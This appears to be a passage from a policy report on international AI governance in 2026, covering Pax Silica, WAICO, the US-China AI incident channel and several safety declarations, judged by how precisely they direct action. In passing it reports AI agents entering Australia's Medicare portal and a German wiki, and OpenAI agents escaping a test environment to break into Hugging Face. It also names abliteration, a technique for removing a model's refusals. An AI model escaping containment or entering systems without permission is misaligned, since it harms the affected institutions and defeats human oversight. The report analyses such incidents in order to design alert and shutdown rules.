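Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, are newer than these groupings and more directly concerned with AI.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | 38 by November 2026 |
| Examples | Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, the EU, India | Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kenya |
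| Main purpose | Secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure | Spread access to AI and coordinate rules and standards |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, in force after three ratifications |
| Decision rule | None in the declaration | Consensus, or two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Emergency procedure | None in the declaration | None among its listed functions |

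Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven countries, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* agree to reduce excessive dependencies and to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The text around this phrase is about foreign companies and investors, though signatories could stretch the phrase to cover a rogue AI agent.

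Ten participants went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the nine that joined the United States: Britain, Israel, India, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, are not among them. The declaration provides for five working groups, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) explains. One will deal with the resilience of technological infrastructure, and the signatories count energy, transport and communications networks as critical infrastructure. This group could handle warnings about AI agents without a new agreement, since an attack on a power grid is already within its remit. It could not simply use the Five Eyes' channels, however,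 because Canada is outside Pax Silica and most of the ten are outside the Five Eyes.

The first 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, and seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to approve it. The agreement will enter into force after two more ratifications.

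One of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI risks collectively, according to an analysis of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. But its functions are mostly about development: matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building skills, aligning rules and standards, and encouraging open-source software. WAICO would also work with the UN and other organisations. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add an incident unit later.

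The voting rule would let WAICO act without unanimity. If all 38 signatories join, 26 will form a quorum, and if all 26 vote, 18 can pass a decision. Magliveras worries more about the early period, when the organisation could have only three members and two would form a quorum. He also notes that companies may contribute to its budget if the Council approves. An incident unit funded this way might have to investigate one of its own donors.

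### Do the two groupings create two camps?

*AI Diplomacy Divides the World* (Chen, 2026) argues that Pax Silica and WAICO have split the world into rival camps and will probably force countries to choose between them. The American government has at least considered forcing that choice. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI opportunities. In the draft, officials wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

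Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) reports that Singapore received it in August, three months after American officials assured Singapore that joining did not mean choosing between the two powers. If Caixin is right, the terms changed after Singapore signed.

Each side also criticizes the other's project. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle". A State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese AI diplomacy begins with promises of partnership and ends in dependency (Capelouto, *Token diplomacy*, 2026).

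So far, though, membership overlaps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) suggests that other countries could do the same. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration and belong to BRICS. Officials from poorer countries often want to buy from both sides. Capelouto found, for example, that Tanzania's technology agency is developing a national model that local firms can build on with either American or Chinese AI.

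Caixin Global offers another answer. It expects the blocs to have separate chip supplies but software that still spreads between them. A government can count chips and stop them at a border, but it cannot do the same with open-weight models, or easily detect when someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. If this forecast is correct, someone in a Pax Silica country could run a dangerous agent on a Chinese model, and neither bloc could handle the incident well without information from the other.

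Middle powers could also form their own coalition. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing power, testing and public purchasing while continuing to work with the United States. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) likewise favours small partnerships based on complementary strengths. Such a group could produce test results that neither superpower controls. It would still depend on American processors, and Brookings expects Washington to react, perhaps with licence conditions on advanced chips.

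The division therefore applies to chips and diplomatic loyalty but is incomplete elsewhere. A promise to warn other governments about incidents may fall outside it, because it does not transfer chips or require anyone to join a rival organisation. But the draft letter is broad enough to discourage even such a promise, so America's partners would be wise to ask Washington before making one.

### Three ways to link the blocs

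#### States that belong to several groupings

A country with a seat in both blocs can take a draft from one to the other. Kazakhstan, for example, could propose the same incident report form in Pax Silica and in WAICO. Such a country could also relay a warning if officials in Washington and Beijing had stopped taking each other's calls. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls these middle powers "technological swing states" and argues that research on the US-China rivalry has often overlooked them.

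Relaying through a third country takes time and gives that country sensitive information. A broker is also easy to pressure, so several would be safer than one. If the United States enforced the position in the draft letter, Kazakhstan would have to leave one of the groupings, and the link would disappear just as relations were getting worse.

ASEAN is a promising broker because it has members in both blocs. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Malaysia, Laos and Vietnam are among those that signed the WAICO agreement. If all 11 members accepted a text on incidents, that would be some early evidence that both blocs could accept it. ASEAN also meets regularly with the American and Chinese governments.

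#### Matching texts

Two blocs can also adopt the same rule separately. Pax Silica's members might agree to notify a government within 72 hours when an AI agent from their territory enters its systems, and WAICO's members might then adopt the same wording. No member would have to sign a document with a rival or recognise the rival's organisation. WAICO would need little change to its mandate, because aligning governance rules is already one of its functions.

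A nuclear precedent dates from the autumn of 1991, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons from deployment. They made these announcements within weeks of each other and without negotiating a treaty. But they set up no inspections, and American officials later disputed whether Russia had done everything it had promised.

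Matching AI texts would have the same weakness. Each bloc could also change its version without asking the other, and a word such as "incident" may mean different things in the English and Chinese texts. Drafters could reduce these problems by attaching a few worked examples to both versions and requiring each bloc to tell the other before making a change. The blocs would also have to exchange contact details, since a duty to notify is of little use if officials do not know whom to call.

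#### Talks between organisations

Regional organisations already hold talks with each other and with the large powers, and some of these talks have produced commitments on AI. In October 2024, ASEAN and the United States promised to cooperate on governance and skills in a joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A month later, the EU's AI Office and Singapore agreed to exchange information on AI safety and test models together. The Singapore agreement is narrower but more useful for handling incidents, because it gives particular officials a reason to work together before one happens.

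Talks between regions have been less specific. EU and African Union leaders met in Luanda in November 2025 and discussed AI as part of digital development. The EU and ASEAN issued a statement on cybersecurity cooperation in 2019, before today's AI agents existed. None of these texts obliges one side to warn the other about an AI incident. The cybersecurity statement is a good place to add such a duty, because an intrusion by an AI agent will often look like an ordinary cyberattack at first.

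An agreement between the EU and the African Union could not stop most dangerous agents, because neither region hosts many frontier developers. But it could help both sides find out sooner that the same agent had attacked them, and they could then approach its home government together.

WAICO's Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The EU or ASEAN could therefore follow its work on risks without joining. An observer would learn what WAICO's members mean by their terms, which is needed to write matching texts.

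### Military AI

WAICO's agreement and the UN scientific panel's mandate cover only civilian AI, so governments discuss military systems separately. The main meetings are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries supported a more detailed text that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

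The United States also leads a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states undertake to design safeguards that let them disengage or deactivate a military system that shows unintended behaviour. This is close to a decision principle, because it connects a situation to an action. But the declaration is non-binding and does not require a state to tell others about the malfunction. A neighbour that sees an armed drone cross its border would still have to work out whether the crossing was deliberate or a malfunction.

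## Talks between the United States and China

Singapore or Kazakhstan can carry a draft between the blocs, but only the US and Chinese governments have authority over most of the companies it would affect. A rule that both governments enforced would therefore reach most frontier developers, even if no other country adopted it.

Each government also treats the other as a reason not to slow down, and PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem. Company executives reason similarly. When Dario Amodei announced a slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). An agreement between Britain and Japan would not remove the fear of falling behind. The United States and China also both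 have nuclear weapons, so a malfunction that one of them mistook for an attack could do far more damage than the incidents of 2026.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation. They compared views of the risks, but the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement.

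The American side called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese press release pointed to a second round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the talks stalled. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this period modest.

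### The nuclear statement of November 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear commitment, which is effectively a red line.

The two governments reached this narrow agreement even though China had suspended broader arms control talks with the United States four months earlier, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Agreement was easier because the promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make this decision.

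The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which it is based. If an AI system that analyses satellite images wrongly reported a missile launch, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a strike, the government could claim to have kept its promise because a human made the decision. The statement also does not define human control or include any means of verification.

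Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the United States and China to identify red lines that both can accept. They could agree, for example, that when an AI system warns of an attack, officers must check the warning against a sensor that does not use AI. Each side would still have to trust the other to comply, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command system.

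### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the AI dialogue, but found it was not particularly interested. The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic presented Mythos, a model whose abilities alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials then quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel.

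Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The American side announced that the two countries would work to keep advanced models away from rogue actors, such as terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but did not mention rogue actors.

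The United States and China both have good reason to want to keep AI models from rogue actors, but this is hard to achieve. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Beijing would have to block a model's release to keep rogue actors from getting it. Blocking releases would undercut China's offer of open technology to poorer countries.

In July, Reuters reported plans for the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *US and China Set for September AI Talks Amid Security Tensions* reports that analysts expected little more than work on common terminology. On 20 September, 28 months after the Geneva talks, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. According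 to Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), they discussed AI as part of their trade talks.

### Two texts of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account late on the last evening, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own the next day, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two accounts' paragraphs on AI together, and they differ in a few places.

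| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

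Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not contain it.

For now the two governments probably mean the same thing, but researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing warning could argue that a break-in by an ordinary agent is not an SI incident because the agent is not superintelligent. The governments could prevent this by attaching a definition to the agreement, without having to settle on one name.

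In the Chinese document, the two militaries also promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a military drone malfunctioned, officials would need to know whether to use that arrangement or the AI channel.

### The incident channel

In November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the incidents would involve each country's own models. The governments have made little else public.

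| Question | What is public | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | Bessent led the American side in negotiating it | Which office answers at night, and whether its staff can interpret an agent's activity log |
| What must each side report? | Serious incidents involving its models | Who judges what is serious, and whether near misses count |
| How fast? | No deadline | Whether the clock starts when the company or the government learns of the incident |
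| What follows an alert? | No agreed step | Whether the sender must stop the agent, share evidence or answer questions |

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, at the New York talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats.

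That condition could exclude some cases where a warning would be most useful. Suppose the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had entered a similar Chinese one. The agent reached no personal data, so an American official might decide that the intrusion threatened nobody's security and send no alert. Chinese investigators who later traced the intrusion to an American company could easily mistake it for espionage. A lower threshold would cover this case but also produce more alerts and reveal more about each side's failures.

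As with warnings between allies, a government can send an alert only about an incident it knows of, and the channel does not by itself require companies to report incidents to their governments.

### What each government wants

Trump has objected to limits on American companies more than to talking with China. Before the September summit, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China agreed and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Days after the summit, he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports.

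Bessent made a more detailed case for the talks in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions, because the two countries would keep competing and their interests would not always align. Michael Kratsios repeated his warning that such talks must not drift towards global governance.

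Xi's main theme is human control of AI. At the White House, he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to maintain it. His statement does not support Trump's claim that China wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. However, Xi did not publicly propose a specific limit, such as a list of actions that an AI agent may not take without a person's approval.

An alert channel is compatible with both positions, because a government can send a warning without restricting any company. Exchanging test methods is probably acceptable too, although each side will hesitate to reveal which dangerous abilities it tests for. A joint rule that could delay an American model's release would go beyond what Trump has accepted.

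### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention any rules for the incident channel or a session of the AI dialogue, which the Chinese government had announced for that month.

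Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise describes him as opposing global rules.

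Even so, Trump's position had shifted slightly since September, when he wanted no new guardrails. Officials could treat the phrase as permission to draft something small, such as a list of incidents that always require an alert. By 5 December neither government had publicly explained what the minimum was or how the channel would work. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit later in December.

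### Chips and export controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. In October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

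These measures make it harder for either side to believe the other's safety arguments. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected tighter controls to follow. American officials can reply that the controls preserve a lead that gives the United States more time to make its systems safe. But Chinese officials may see a proposal to limit the largest training runs as another way to hold China back.

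A warning about an escaped agent doesn't involve chips, so the channel could in principle survive a trade dispute. But Bessent handles both subjects, and China has previously suspended arms control talks in protest over a different issue. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. However, the trade talks put AI on the agenda of senior officials who meet often, which the Geneva talks never did. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who suggested that easier agreements, such as on farm goods, could build trust for harder ones.

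### A habit of talking

Sceptics doubt that the talks will lead to much. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. Politics at home may also weaken the talks. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) judged that Trump had gained little from the year's three summits, and a future US administration that agreed would have less reason to continue the talks.

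Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) take the opposing view in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. They argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

An alert about an AI accident is more informative when the country sending it usually reports accidents. Suppose American officials find a Chinese AI agent in a power grid and think an attack and an accident equally likely. If China would promptly report 80% of accidents and falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents, an alert lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to 20%. If China would report only 20% of accidents, the probability stays at 50%, because an alert is equally likely after an attack or an accident.

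The habit also carries a risk, because officials who are used to receiving alerts will be alarmed when none comes. In the first case, the probability of an attack rises to 80% if there is no alert. A broken telephone line or an official who is afraid to report bad news could then make a crisis worse. The two governments would need to test the line regularly and agree on what to do when one side has not yet understood its own incident.

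Kreps is mainly concerned with joint restraint, while a habit of talking serves to prevent misunderstandings, so both arguments can be right. The Asia Society's objection is more damaging, because a habit requires the same offices to meet repeatedly. The record since 2024 supports that objection. The two governments met once and planned a second meeting, then went silent until a new model frightened them both. Meeting on schedule during the next serious dispute over chips or Taiwan would be better evidence of a habit than a fourth friendly summit.

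### Why two governments are not enough

Even a reliable channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia about the Medicare break-in or the German wiki's moderators about the agents on their pages, because neither government has promised to pass on what it learns through such a channel. The two governments might also define a serious incident as one that harms either of them, which would exclude an attack on a hospital network in Kenya.

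The United States and China cannot stop every dangerous system either, because only the government of the country where a downloaded model runs can order someone to switch it off. The nuclear statement has a similar gap, because Russia did not join it or the comparable promise that Britain and France made with the United States in 2022.

Other governments can still use what the United States and China agree on. If Washington and Beijing published their definition of an incident, the UN's Global Dialogue or ASEAN could adopt it. The two could also promise to alert any country if one of their AI agents enters it. This would do them little harm beyond some embarrassment, and it would give the other 191 UN members a reason to support an agreement they had no part in making.

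## Writing principles that tell governments what to do

If the United States and China promised to alert any country that one of their AI agents entered, an official would have to decide whether the promise applied, perhaps with incomplete logs. The wording would determine how hard that decision was. Between September and December 2026, governments and companies produced four prominent texts on controlling AI, but very few of their clauses would help the official decide.

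### The six parts of a decision principle

A usable decision principle has six parts. The example in the table completes the rule suggested earlier for the Medicare break-in by adding a review and explaining what counts as learning of an intrusion.

| Part | Question it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen? | An AI agent enters a foreign government's computers without permission |
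| Standard of evidence | How sure must someone be? | Activity logs give reasonable grounds to believe it |
| Responsible party | Who must act? | The developer, then its home government |
| Action | What must they do? | Suspend the agent, then warn the affected government |
| Deadline | By when, and counted from what moment? | At once for the suspension, 72 hours for the warning, from when the developer has the evidence |
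| Review | When does someone reconsider the measure and the rule? | Both governments examine the case after 30 days |

The parts of a rule depend on one another. A deadline needs a starting point, which the standard of evidence sets. OpenAI told Australia about the break-in at least seven weeks after it happened, but whether that would have been late under a 72-hour rule depends on when the company had enough evidence. If a rule doesn't name who is responsible, a developer and its government can each wait for the other to act. A scheduled review makes a drastic action easier to accept, because a company that suspends an agent by mistake knows when it can argue for a restart.

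A drafter can tell whether a clause directs an action or only states an aim by asking whether an outsider could later verify that the party kept its promise. For example, anyone with access to the messages can check whether a government received a warning within 72 hours, but honest observers might never agree on whether AI had remained under human control.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

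The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories to a statement published on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) names leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, as well as the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. The statement stayed open to other leaders. France, whose absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, hosted its own declaration seven weeks later.

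The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

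That last phrase links a trigger to an action, so it is the beginning of a decision principle. But the institution doesn't exist, the thresholds have no values, and the signatories only ask UN members to explore the idea. The leaders direct their request for mandatory testing at companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promises to pass such a law.

### The Paris Declaration

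On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Élysée calls the resulting text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first to sign the Paris call. The Dutch list of signatories, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and names nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society and research organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. According to Stanciuc's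 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration's verbs show how much each clause requires. Policy makers "commit" to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern. This clause specifies who is responsible, what they will do and what standard of evidence applies, but it sets no deadline. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

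Other clauses only state aims. Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They commit to support outside evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", so a company could decline an evaluation and still claim to have met the commitment.

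#### Shutdown mechanisms

In another clause, developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that let them halt any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. The mention of internal use is valuable because rules for products on the market can miss cases like that of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment.

However, the developers promise to have a shutdown mechanism but don't promise to use it in any stated situation. OpenAI could apparently already stop its agents on the German wiki, but the wiki's moderators needed a rule that obliged the company to do so. The declaration gives restrictions and pauses as examples of fail-safe mechanisms, so a developer could argue that it complies even if it cannot stop a model completely. The clause reasonably leaves out models that other people have downloaded, because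 no developer could honestly promise to switch those off.

#### Rapid alerts

The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. In a more specific but weaker sentence, they recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Suppose an OpenAI agent entered a Canadian government database. OpenAI and Canada have both signed the declaration, but it does not specify which office the company must tell or how soon, and it does not define "serious".

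The clause does define a useful scope. It covers "AI control incidents" as well as cyberattacks, and "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses. It also covers warnings between companies, between governments, and from companies to governments. A later drafter could keep this scope and add a deadline and a list of contacts.

### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

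The Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to conclude through the G20 in 2027, is still a proposal without signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out its four "guardrails" on 30 November 2026 in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
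- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become decision principles fairly easily, because each names someone who would have to act. The fourth is only an aim. The same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill that would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. British officials can evidently write a precise duty when they need only their own parliament's consent. Burnham said that Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and these could include the missing numbers.

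The Dumfries House Principles came from outside government. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and a British charity then ran confidential talks that led to ten principles, published on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants but does not list signatories. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Neither account names a Chinese company.

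Most of the ten principles are broad, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they also require AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, and require developers to address "potential existential risks". The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

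Each principle comes with practical implications, and one of these is close to a decision principle. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), anyone subject to a high-stakes decision involving AI, such as one about health or justice, should be able to appeal to a human. This would help a patient or a defendant, but not a government whose computers an AI agent had entered. The lack of deadlines is consistent with the foundation's intention not to prescribe a regulatory system.

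Google reportedly accepted these principles but did not sign the Paris Declaration, which promised shutdown mechanisms. One reason may be that companies generally find it easier to endorse a value than a duty that someone could later accuse them of neglecting.

### How the four texts compare

| Part | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact (proposed) | Dumfries House Principles |
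|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a model; "serious" incidents; capability thresholds without values | "Serious" incidents and precursor signals, undefined | AI "going wrong"; incidents | Use of AI in the most consequential decisions |
| Standard of evidence | None | "Reasonable grounds", for whistleblowers only | None | None in the headline principles |
| Responsible party | Companies, governments and UN members, as groups | Policy makers and developers, sometimes separately | Developers and independent experts | Mostly unstated |
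| Action | Test models, share incident reports, explore an institution | Build shutdown mechanisms, disclose risks, publish findings, protect whistleblowers | Report incidents, allow outside checks, step in | Offer an appeal to a human |
| Deadline | None | None ("timely") | None ("quick") | None in the headline principles |
| Review | None | None | None so far | None in the headline principles |

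The texts cover actions best and evidence, deadlines and review worst. Drafters probably find actions easier to include because a signatory can endorse testing or reporting without agreeing to do it by a certain date. If a text also sets a deadline and a standard of evidence, other parties can show that a government or company broke its promise.

### Teeth, and the case for starting without them

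The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the Paris Declaration was too weak, Stanciuc reported a day after the signing. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had argued for such limits in September 2025, when more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders called for red lines by the end of 2026. In HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), Segerie said that nations unable to agree on what to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

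Critics made similar points about the separate text from the February 2025 summit in Paris. In an article in Deccan Herald, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called ambiguous pledges a step backwards. The article also criticized the lack of clear capability thresholds and of a deadline for binding international law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries principles but said recent cyberattacks showed that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens, according to Thesis9.

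A text can be weak because it has no legal force or because it is too vague for anyone to identify a breach. Drafters can fix the vagueness without writing a treaty. The American government's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which major developers accepted in September 2026, is an example. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force expects developers to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Companies face no known penalty for missing these dates, but on 1 January a journalist could ask any of them the yes-or-no question of whether it had a safety team.

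Governments have good reasons to start with non-binding language. They avoid the delays of a treaty and can invite companies to sign. They can also correct bad rules more easily, which matters because some of the first rules will probably be bad.

A non-binding text can also serve as a draft for a treaty. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not promptly warn its neighbours, and Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Governments then adopted a binding convention on early notification within five months, using the guidelines as a starting point. The guidelines had not secured a prompt warning, but they saved negotiators a great deal of time. The Paris alert clause would save negotiators less time, because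 it states what it covers but sets out no procedure to copy.

### The demand for a moratorium

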